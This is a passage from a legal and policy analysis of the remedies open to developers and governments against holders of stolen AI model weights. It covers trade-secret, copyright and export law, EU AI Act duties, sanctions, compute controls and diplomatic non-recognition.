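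Import bans offer little help. The US International Trade Commission can block imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets, but in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) a federal appeals court ruled that this power covers physical articles but not files sent over the internet.

### Copyright

Developers may have no copyright in model weights. If they do, it would be very useful against holders, because copyright doesn't depend on secrecy. An owner can act against someone who copied a work innocently, even after the work has spread across the internet.

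Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are "largely not copyrightable", since a court could see them as purely functional. Copyright protects human expression, but a training algorithm sets the numbers in a model. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves the question more open. Copyright can protect training software but not the mathematical method, and it is unsettled whether developers become the authors of the weights by choosing the data, algorithms and settings.

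The same paper raises the possibility that if weights are a compressed version of the training data, they may contain copies or adaptations of other people's books, pictures and songs. Two European courts disagreed about this in November 2025. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the works, while a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. If the Munich view prevails, a music publisher might be able to sue a holder for copying the weights even when the developer could not, but the publisher could also sue the developer.

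The EU's separate database right probably doesn't protect weights either, because developers create them. In a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data doesn't count towards the right.

This uncertainty affects takedowns. American platforms routinely remove files after receiving a copyright notice. Meta sent such a notice in 2023 against a GitHub project that helped people download the leaked LLaMA weights. If nobody owns a copyright in weights, platforms have no duty under copyright law to remove them, and a sender who knowingly misstates its rights can be liable. Most platforms will probably comply anyway, because keeping a stolen file online earns them little. A developer has a stronger copyright claim if its own software code leaked along with the weights.

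Contracts don't help much against strangers such as thieves because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, terms of service bind only the parties who deal with the AI company. The developer can sue an insider or a hosting partner for breach, since they did agree to terms, but some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction in court over its model terms. They object that strong private control chills research and competition, but that objection has much less force when someone broke in and took the weights.

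### Whether a copied file is stolen property

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to a computer. It covers someone who breaks into a developer's servers, even from abroad, but not someone who later buys the stolen weights, unless the buyer helped with the break-in or conspired in it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may not cover insiders either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, although he used it for a bad purpose. An engineer who has permission to open the weights and copies them for a rival is in a similar position, though trade-secret law still applies to him.

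Stolen-property law looks more promising because it covers people who receive and keep stolen goods, but whether it covers model weights may depend on how they were taken. The National Stolen Property Act applies to goods worth at least $5,000 that cross a state or national border. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), an appeals court held that trading code was not "goods" in the form in which a Goldman Sachs programmer had taken it, by uploading it to a server in Germany. A year later the same court upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, who had printed another bank's trading code on paper and carried it home. On this reasoning, weights are stolen goods if the thief carries them out on a company hard drive, but not if the thief uploads them.

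State law can differ. In 2018 New York's highest court upheld Aleynikov's conviction under a state law on secret scientific material, because the copy took up physical space on the server's disk.

How the law classifies weights matters most to someone who acquires them in good faith. Under American law, someone who innocently buys a stolen painting generally has to return it, because a thief can't pass on ownership. If courts treated weights the same way, the developer could demand that every buyer delete them. Trade-secret law gives an innocent buyer much more protection.

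### Export control over weights

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule created an export control specifically for closed model weights, under ECCN 4E091.

The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials were to refuse licences by default, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Exports to users in certain trusted countries, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, needed no licence. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule also covered weights made abroad with certain American chips or equipment, and that the Bureau didn't think any existing model was yet large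 enough to be covered.

The rule excluded weights that had been "published", as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one. A holder could therefore have posted a stolen copy on a public site and argued that the control no longer applied. The government would presumably have answered that a thief can't lift an export control by committing another offence, but nobody tested this argument.

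The control never had any practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Some accounts wrongly treat the 2025 announcement as the end of the rule, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, dates the repeal to Trump's return to office. The control formally ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule on remote access to chips removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A prosecutor could hardly rely on the control for the eighteen months between the announcement and the removal, because the government had publicly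 said it would not enforce it.

A working control could have applied to anyone who knowingly held stolen weights, although it wouldn't have stopped a thief, who would ignore the licence requirement. US export regulations forbid people to buy, store or use a controlled item when they know it was exported illegally, so a foreign company that knowingly ran a stolen copy could have broken export law as well as trade-secret law. With the control gone, unpublished American weights probably belong to the residual class of items that need a licence only for certain destinations, users and uses, such as embargoed countries and parties on the Entity List.

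### The letter of 12 June 2026

The US government can also control an item without adding it to a control list. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect immediately and aren't made public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

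On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent one to Anthropic about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after a report that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Because the company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

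The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

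Critics objected most strongly to treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter also covered every foreign person, although the military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

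The government had a case too. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. Commerce could also argue that access to a model allows distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the directive on 23 June, but the government withdrew the directive a week later, so a court had much less reason to rule.

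Most of these objections would not apply if Commerce used such a letter to control a stolen copy. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says export rules are built around transfers of an identifiable item, and a file of weights is such an item. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. If Commerce learned that an American company held a stolen model, it could write to the company and require a licence before the file went abroad or a foreign employee handled it. Commerce would still need a legal ground that fitted the facts, such as a real risk that the file would reach Chinese military intelligence.

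A letter also needs a known recipient, so it is useless against an unidentified hacker. A foreign company could receive one, but if it had no American business or suppliers, the letter would be little more than a warning.

### Whether the holder becomes a "provider" in the EU

The EU's AI Act might apply to a holder that sells a stolen model openly. The Act covers providers who put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). It would be odd to require a lawful developer to test its model for dangerous abilities but not require the same of a thief selling that model.

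A provider of a general-purpose model is someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Read literally, this definition excludes a holder who sells access to a stolen model, because the holder places the model on the market but did not develop it or have it developed.

Altering the model probably doesn't change this. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

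Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, and another company builds the model into a system and sells the system there, the second company is treated as the model's provider. The Commission wrote this for lawful business partners, but it suits a stolen unreleased model, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for it. It works much less well if the developer already sells the stolen model in Europe. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition of a provider means.

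A holder that builds a chatbot around the stolen model more clearly counts as the provider of an AI *system*, because it developed the chatbot. Unless the system counts as high-risk, the holder's duties are light, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

If the holder counts as the model's provider, it must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A thief usually doesn't know what data the developer used, so it can't write an honest summary. For the most capable models, the holder must also assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model. In practice, treating the holder as a provider would mostly let the EU ban the model without proving who stole it.

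The EU AI Act doesn't help with a state that secretly uses a stolen model for research, because the state puts nothing on the market. The Act also excludes military, defence and national-security uses. A company without assets in Europe could ignore a fine, though a withdrawal order would make it harder to keep European customers.

### Duties without rights

Officials may hesitate to call a thief a "provider" because doing so could seem to accept its claim to the model. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar worry about tax law in *James v. United States* (1961), where a union official had embezzled more than $738,000 and left it off his tax returns. The Court had held in *Commissioner v. Wilcox* (1946) that embezzled money wasn't income, because the embezzler had no right to it and had to pay it back. In *James*, it overruled *Wilcox* and held that someone who gets money without agreeing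 to repay it, and can spend it freely, has income even if he got it unlawfully.

Paying tax on the embezzled money didn't make it his, and the union could still demand it back. He owed the tax because he controlled the money, so no one had to decide who owned it. Similarly, one can argue that duties under the AI Act come from selling a model in Europe, whoever owns it. Filing the right documents doesn't make a holder the owner of the weights.

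This seems right about legal ownership, but the analogy has limits. The court in *Wilcox* worried that a tax would let the government collect the embezzler's money before the victim could, and a large fine on a holder could similarly leave less for the developer. A government could address this by letting the developer collect first.

The official standing a holder could gain by complying with AI rules is a bigger problem. Tax returns are confidential, and declaring income doesn't win a company customers, but compliance with these rules is much more visible. A provider from outside the EU has to appoint a representative there, and the Commission publishes a list of the most capable models, so a stolen model could appear on an official list under the holder's name. The holder could then advertise itself as a company that works with regulators. This might well reassure a bank's compliance department,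 even though the AI Act gives general-purpose models no seal of approval.

Many buyers probably wouldn't care whether a holder had filed its paperwork, judging by how widely American firms use Chinese open-weight models. Cautious and heavily regulated buyers would care, and a holder that wants to look respectable needs them as customers.

On balance, imposing duties on the holder is justified if officials choose those duties carefully. Requiring the holder to report incidents, secure the file and obey an order to stop selling reduces harm and gives it little to boast about, while a public listing does the opposite. If a regulator has to list the model, it can state beside the entry that the listing doesn't settle who owns the weights, and include the same disclaimer in every letter. If the holder later claimed that the authorities had led it to expect permission, it would have a weak case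 in the EU, because EU courts don't protect such expectations when the claimant has plainly broken the rules. Whether the holder can refuse to register because doing so would incriminate it is a separate question.

### Which law reaches which holder

| Kind of holder | Law that reaches it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | Computer-crime and trade-secret law | Police have to identify the hacker, who may be abroad |
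| Insider | Trade-secret law; employment contract | US hacking law may not cover someone with permission to open the files |
| Extortion group | Computer-crime law, including offences of extortion; trade-secret law | Members are often anonymous or in countries that won't hand them over |
| Company that knowingly buys a copy | Trade-secret law, civil and (in the US) criminal | A judgment has little effect if the company has no customers or assets where the developer sues |
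| Good-faith acquirer | Trade-secret law, once it has reason to know | No liability for earlier use; a court may allow further use for a fee |
| Member of the public with a leaked copy | Trade-secret law while the weights are still secret; copyright, if there is any | A wide leak ends secrecy, and copyright in weights is doubtful |
| Company selling a stolen model in the EU | Trade-secret law; AI Act duties for any system it builds on the model | It is unclear whether the company is also the provider of the model |
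| Foreign state | US criminal law, against individual agents | State immunity blocks most lawsuits, and secret or military use is outside the AI Act |

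## Cutting the holder off: prosecution, sanctions and denial of computing power

A government can act against a holder without speaking to it. It can ask hosts to take the files down, bring charges, name the holder in public, cut off its supply of American technology, freeze its assets and try to keep it away from the chips it needs to run the model. The later steps generally require more evidence and the agreement of more departments.

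As far as is publicly known, no government has taken any of these steps against a holder of stolen frontier weights. The closest current case is the US response to distillation. American officials accuse Chinese companies of collecting models' answers, but nobody has shown that these companies have the weights. A holder of the weights, unlike a company distilling a model, doesn't need continued access to the developer's service.

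### The US response to distillation

In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among them. On 23 April the White House addressed the complaint in a memorandum, NSTM-4, written by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The memorandum said the distillation campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and tricks to get past the models' restrictions, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

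NSTM-4 imposed no penalties. It promised to share information with American AI companies, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains.

The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a stronger bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from American models and those who had supplied them with fake accounts. The government would report to Congress, update its findings every year for three years and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add the offenders to the Entity List. The president would also be allowed, but not required, to freeze their assets.

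The bill was still not law in mid-November 2026, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Just Security wrote in the spring that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder proposal from October, under which the federal standards agency NIST would help companies counter distillation.

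Critics of the Model Theft Act object to its definition of the offence and its standard of evidence. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the definition relies on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. Experts it quotes would prefer to require deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction. They also worry that the government could put a company on the public list based only on an AI developer's claim, and want it to publish a summary of the evidence in each case. A similar law on stolen weights wouldn't need to rely on terms of service, but it would need the same check on the evidence, because the developer would again be both the victim and the main witness.

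### Notices to hosts and cloud providers

The fastest measure is to write to the hosting platform or cloud provider. A platform can remove published weights within hours, and a cloud provider can close the account of a customer who is running them. The holder then loses its audience or its rented machines but still has a copy of the weights.

The holder can then move to another provider, perhaps in a country where providers can ignore the letter. Cloud companies don't normally look through their customers' files, and an encrypted copy looks like any other data, so the letter has to identify a particular account. If the holder sells access through a website, the authorities can seize its domain. The US Justice Department seized domains tied to the tools of QTFY, a China-linked hacking group, in August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*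 (2026). A new domain costs a few dollars, so a seizure mostly just delays the holder.

In the distillation case, the AI companies did most of this work themselves by detecting and closing accounts, which seems to have hurt Chinese developers. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November date for a flagship model, GLM-5.5, and an unnamed source partly attributed this to better safeguards against distillation. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a second-hand account, adds that Moonshot switched to distilling models from Google and Meta.

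Closing accounts may have hurt distillers more than any other measure, but it would not work on a holder of stolen weights, who has no account with the developer to lose.

### Prosecution

Charges can lead to prison for an individual if the police can reach him. If they can't, he still has to avoid every country that might hand him over. An engineer who wants an international career will mind this much more than an intelligence officer will. A company risks fines, and its banks and partners may stop dealing with it before any verdict.

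Prosecution is slow. Police arrested Linwei Ding in March 2024, and his conviction came almost two years later, although he lived in California and had worked for the company he stole from. A case against someone in China or Russia may never reach a courtroom. If the suspect might travel, prosecutors should keep the indictment sealed and other officials should put off naming him in public.

In April 2026 the House's China committee planned to recommend that officials refer distillation cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. No charges over distillation are publicly known. Cases over stolen weights would be easier to prosecute because trade-secret law fits them much better.

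### Public naming

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies found that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the companies had bought access through resellers that the advisory calls "transfer stations".

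Agreeing on the contents of such an advisory takes much longer than the day needed to publish it. This one came seven months after OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations.

There is little evidence that naming companies changed their behaviour. Moonshot was among those accused in February, and in September Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges to Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Some of those exchanges may date from before February, so the figure doesn't prove that the first accusations failed. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation.

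Publicly naming those responsible is more useful when it gives other people something to act on. The September advisory described warning signs that AI companies could look for and suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If weights were stolen, the government could publish the files' hashes so that any host could find exact copies, though this would confirm the loss.

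### The Entity List

Officials usually refuse licences to supply a listed company, so a listing could hurt a holder that needs Nvidia chips. But the list restricts only what a company can receive. American customers may still buy from the company, so a holder that already had its hardware could keep selling a stolen model in the United States unless another law prohibited it.

Legally, it is quite easy to add a company to the U.S. Entity List. On 25 November 2026 the Commerce Department added the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six others because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule contains no claim that any diversion took place. A government with good intelligence about a holder could therefore list it without proof that would stand up in court.

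Politics is the main obstacle. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) carries a Reuters report from June that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and over 100 other companies to the list in 2025. The administration then held back the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By then Commerce had added no one since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In mid-November Hansen was still calling for listings over distillation, and the Megaspeed group was added to the list over chips. Commerce is not publicly known to have listed any company for distillation.

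A listed company can also work through a related one. The United States listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but didn't add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025, some of which had helped it get round the restrictions in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. A later rule automatically extended listings to companies at least half owned by a listed one. The Commerce Department suspended that rule until 10 November 2026 after trade talks with China, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025).

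Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, an accusation it disputes. About six months later it released GLM-4.5, one of the strongest open-weight models of its time. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, concludes that such restrictions backfire. One company's success is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and GLM-4.5 ran on American chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. But the case shows that a listing alone may not slow a capable company much.

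### Blocking assets

Blocking sanctions are harsher. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can freeze a foreign party's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. A holder that sells a model would lose its American customers, payment services and hosting, and many foreign banks would avoid it too. Once the evidence is ready, the freeze takes effect on the day it is announced.

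The government may not need the Model Theft Act to sanction a holder of stolen weights. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, already requires the president to identify foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security. He must then choose penalties from a list that includes blocking their assets. A foreign company that knowingly ran a stolen frontier model would be a natural target.

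Blocking does little to a foreign intelligence service, which keeps no money in American banks, or to a gang that nobody can identify. It can also hurt bystanders. Just Security warns that sanctions on Chinese labs would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on those labs' open-weight models. A firm that has already downloaded a free model may not know whether it can still install updates or ask the lab for help. A holder's innocent customers would have a similar problem, which would be more urgent if the model ran on the holder's servers and stopped overnight. Just Security suggests dealing with this through wind-down periods and general licences, which allow whole categories of transaction to continue.

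### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country, such as Malaysia. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or one of a group of restricted countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

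The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation and added up over all the chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. An article by the US broadcaster VOA puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both can be right, since they imply roughly 16,000 TPP per H100 or H200 and 36,000 per more advanced chip, which fits a newer generation with a little over twice the power.

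A company can't avoid the rule by splitting work between sites that operate as one, because their capacity is counted together. The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres that were serving such companies before the rule came out need a licence by 17 February 2027 to carry on, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users are exempt.

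Cloud firms have reason to complain, because a data centre has to know who owns its customers and sometimes whom those customers work for. The rule also covers a non-Chinese tenant that trains models for a Chinese company. If the data centre can't supply this information, the law presumes the chip supplier knew of the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt from the licence requirement, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale also doubts that Commerce has the power to impose all of this, since the bill on remote access that came up in the dispute over the Fable directive never became law.

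Reports of the rule's effect are mostly forecasts so far. When the rule was a week old, an unnamed source told Reuters that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which was already late, could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said that Moonshot, which trains on rented chips and prefers overseas providers, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all foreign computing power. GSMinfo relays a report that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe, although the rule applies there too.

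The United States has also loosened some controls on chip exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, began to consider licences case by case for selling chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, including the H200, to China itself.

More importantly, the delays come from training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote access would mainly affect pretraining, the very large first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. Someone who steals a finished model's weights skips that stage, so the expected damage to Moonshot is weak evidence of how the rule would affect a thief.

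### How much computing power a holder needs

A holder has to fit the whole model into the memory of its chips, even to serve one person. Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, the 750 billion parameters of Z.AI's GLM-5.4 take up 750 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for GLM-5.4. GLM-5.5, which reportedly has 3 trillion parameters, needs three such servers. These estimates are consistent with Z.AI's statement, reported in Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*, that its older and smaller GLM-4.5 could run on eight of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips.

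The same servers can answer many people at once, so at first the number of chips needed grows much more slowly than the number of users. According to figures DeepSeek published for one day in February 2025, its service used about 1,800 H800 chips on average and produced 168 billion tokens of output. H800s have roughly the computing power of H100s. At that rate, 750 chips, the threshold in the November rule, would produce about 70 billion tokens a day, enough to give 7 million people 10,000 tokens each, or about 7,500 words.

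DeepSeek's model needed unusually little computing power per token. If a stolen frontier model needed ten times as much, the same chips would serve 700,000 people. If the users were running AI agents that each used a million tokens a day, the chips would serve only 7,000. These are rough estimates, and a thief's engineers would probably get less out of the hardware than DeepSeek's did.

| What the holder does | Chips needed (H100 or H200 class) | Share of the rule's threshold |
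|---|---|---|
| Runs a model of 750 billion parameters for one person | 8 | 1% |
| Runs a model of 3 trillion parameters for one person | 24 | 3% |
| Serves 7 million light users with a model as cheap to run as DeepSeek's | 750 | 100% |
| Serves 700,000 light users with a model ten times as expensive to run | 750 | 100% |

An insider, an activist or an extortion group that wants to use the model needs only 1% to 3% of the threshold, and the rule doesn't cover it anyway unless it works through a company from a restricted country. A state that runs a stolen model in secret for research might use thousands of chips, but would surely keep them at home. The rule could affect a Chinese company that served a stolen model to a mass market from foreign data centres, or that rented a large cluster abroad to train the model further. Such companies are a small share of the holders a government might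 worry about, and probably not the most dangerous.

Eight chips are an ordinary order for a university or a mid-sized company, so a threshold low enough to catch such orders would put all of these customers through ownership checks. The checks still wouldn't reveal which model a customer was running. A notice about a particular account is a better tool against a small holder.

### Whether optional sanctions leave more room to bargain

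Just Security defends the Model Theft Act's optional sanctions because discretion gives the president leverage. Since he "may" freeze a company's assets, he can delay the penalty, tie it to the company's conduct or use it in diplomacy, none of which he could do if the law forced him to act. For example, he could hold off if a Chinese lab ended its campaigns, gave up its fake accounts and made commitments that the US could verify.

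A penalty with no exceptions gives a company no reason to change, because it expects sanctions whatever it does. But mandatory sanctions laws in the United States usually include a waiver. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act requires the president to penalise those he identifies, but lets him waive the penalty in the national interest if he tells Congress. He can offer a company that waiver in return for better behaviour, so he has much the same room to bargain as he would if sanctions were optional, except that he has to justify doing nothing.

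The Entity List suggests that this difference matters. Officials have had discretion over DeepSeek since 2025 and reportedly used it to protect relations with Beijing. Published accounts don't indicate that DeepSeek gave anything up in return. A lab could reasonably conclude that its treatment depends on the next trade talks and has little to do with whether it distilled American models. Just Security itself calls the long record of disappointing US responses to Chinese technology theft a "fair warning", and says the new powers will deter nobody until the government uses them or credibly threatens to.

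Governments also have less to bargain over with a holder of stolen weights than with a distiller, because nobody can confirm that a holder has deleted its last copy, while a developer can see in its logs whether a distiller has stopped. A holder could still offer concessions that officials can check, such as closing a service it offers to the public or naming the seller.

On this evidence, mandatory sanctions with a waiver look better than purely optional ones. But an administration that doesn't want to impose them may avoid making the finding that triggers them. The Model Theft Act's deadline for an assessment would help prevent this, so the best law might combine the Act's compulsory investigation with the older law's compulsory penalty and waiver.

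### The case for refusing all dealings

Since all these measures work without the holder's cooperation, a government could reasonably refuse ever to talk to holders. This policy is easy to explain and hard for a holder to exploit. If one thief gets a licence, a reduced penalty or even a meeting with a minister, the next will expect the same, and stealing weights becomes more attractive. A holder can also advertise any contact as acceptance. And because nobody can verify that a holder has deleted the weights, the government may make concessions and get nothing in return.

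The argument is strongest against an extortion group, which stole the weights to make someone bargain, and weakest against a good-faith acquirer, who might well stop using the model once told where it came from. Refusing to tell the acquirer would punish the wrong party and leave the copy in use.

Cutting a company off can also make things worse. A company that has lost its bank accounts, suppliers and servers still has the file, and it no longer has a business to protect by keeping the weights private. It might publish them out of spite or sell them to a foreign state. A government can still impose the heaviest penalties, but this risk is a reason to secure whatever copies the police can reach before doing so.

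Sanctions meant to change a holder's behaviour also require some contact, because the holder must learn how to get them lifted. Even the bargain that Just Security describes, in which a lab offers commitments and the president holds off, involves someone receiving and checking the offer. A government can answer a holder's messages while refusing to pay it or license its copy.

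## Talking to a holder without recognising its claim

Diplomats have long had to deal with rebels, breakaway regions and juntas without accepting their claims, and lawyers have developed rules and standard wording for doing so. Hardly any of these rules bind a government dealing with stolen weights, but the wording is useful, and the older cases show what these groups gained from contact despite the wording.

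### Recognition depends on intention

In international law, recognising a state means accepting it as a state, with the rights and duties that follow. The *Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), which the United States and Latin American countries signed in Montevideo, allows recognition to be express or tacit. Tacit recognition requires an act that "implies the intention of recognizing the new state". Governments can therefore trade, exchange prisoners or hold talks with a party they don't recognise, as long as their actions don't imply that they intend to recognise it.

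Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, agreed in *Recognition of States in International Law* (1944) that the law permits "various forms of intercourse short of recognition". He developed the point about intention in a 1947 book. He would infer recognition of a state from only a few acts, such as opening formal diplomatic relations or signing a treaty that comprehensively regulates relations between two states.

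His article also explains why recognising a party too early is wrong. A country wrongs another state if it recognises rebels whom that state still has a real prospect of defeating. A developer that is still suing a holder is in a similar position, and a regulator that accepted the holder's claim would be deciding the case against the developer.

The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht thought that states should recognise rebels who had won, because law has to follow the facts. He made an exception for facts that are themselves unlawful, and a thief's possession of weights is unlawful. On his reasoning, a holder that had run its copy successfully for two years couldn't argue that this made the copy legitimate.

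### Situations that states must not accept

States must sometimes refuse recognition. Article 41 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, forbids them to recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm. Peremptory norms are rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. The UN's commentary on the article extends the duty to acts that would imply recognition, and gives Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990 as an example. Even the injured state can't waive the breach, because it concerns all states.

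Stealing a file doesn't breach a peremptory norm, even if a government does it. Article 41 therefore doesn't stop a developer from licensing its model to the thief, or a government from approving the deal. Article 41 might apply if an army captured a data centre during a war of aggression.

An official can write that a developer and a holder disagree about who may use a model, without taking the holder's side. Two rulings support this by analogy. In a case between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice held that giving a state immunity from lawsuits doesn't mean accepting its conduct as lawful. In a case between Ukraine and Russia, an arbitral tribunal held that UN resolutions on Crimea didn't prevent it from recognising that a dispute over Crimea's status existed. In a plain case of theft, however, the official should avoid even the word "dispute", because it puts the thief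 and the victim on the same level.

Article 41 also forbids states from giving aid that helps maintain the unlawful situation. The commentary treats this as a separate duty because a state can assist a wrongdoer without recognising the situation as lawful. The distinction matters when a holder asks for technical help.

### The Namibia opinion

The International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971) gives the most detailed guidance on everyday dealings. South Africa had governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate and stayed after the UN ended it. The court advised that UN members had to avoid dealings that implied South Africa's presence was legal. They couldn't make treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia or send consuls to Namibia, and they had to avoid economic dealings that "may entrench its authority".

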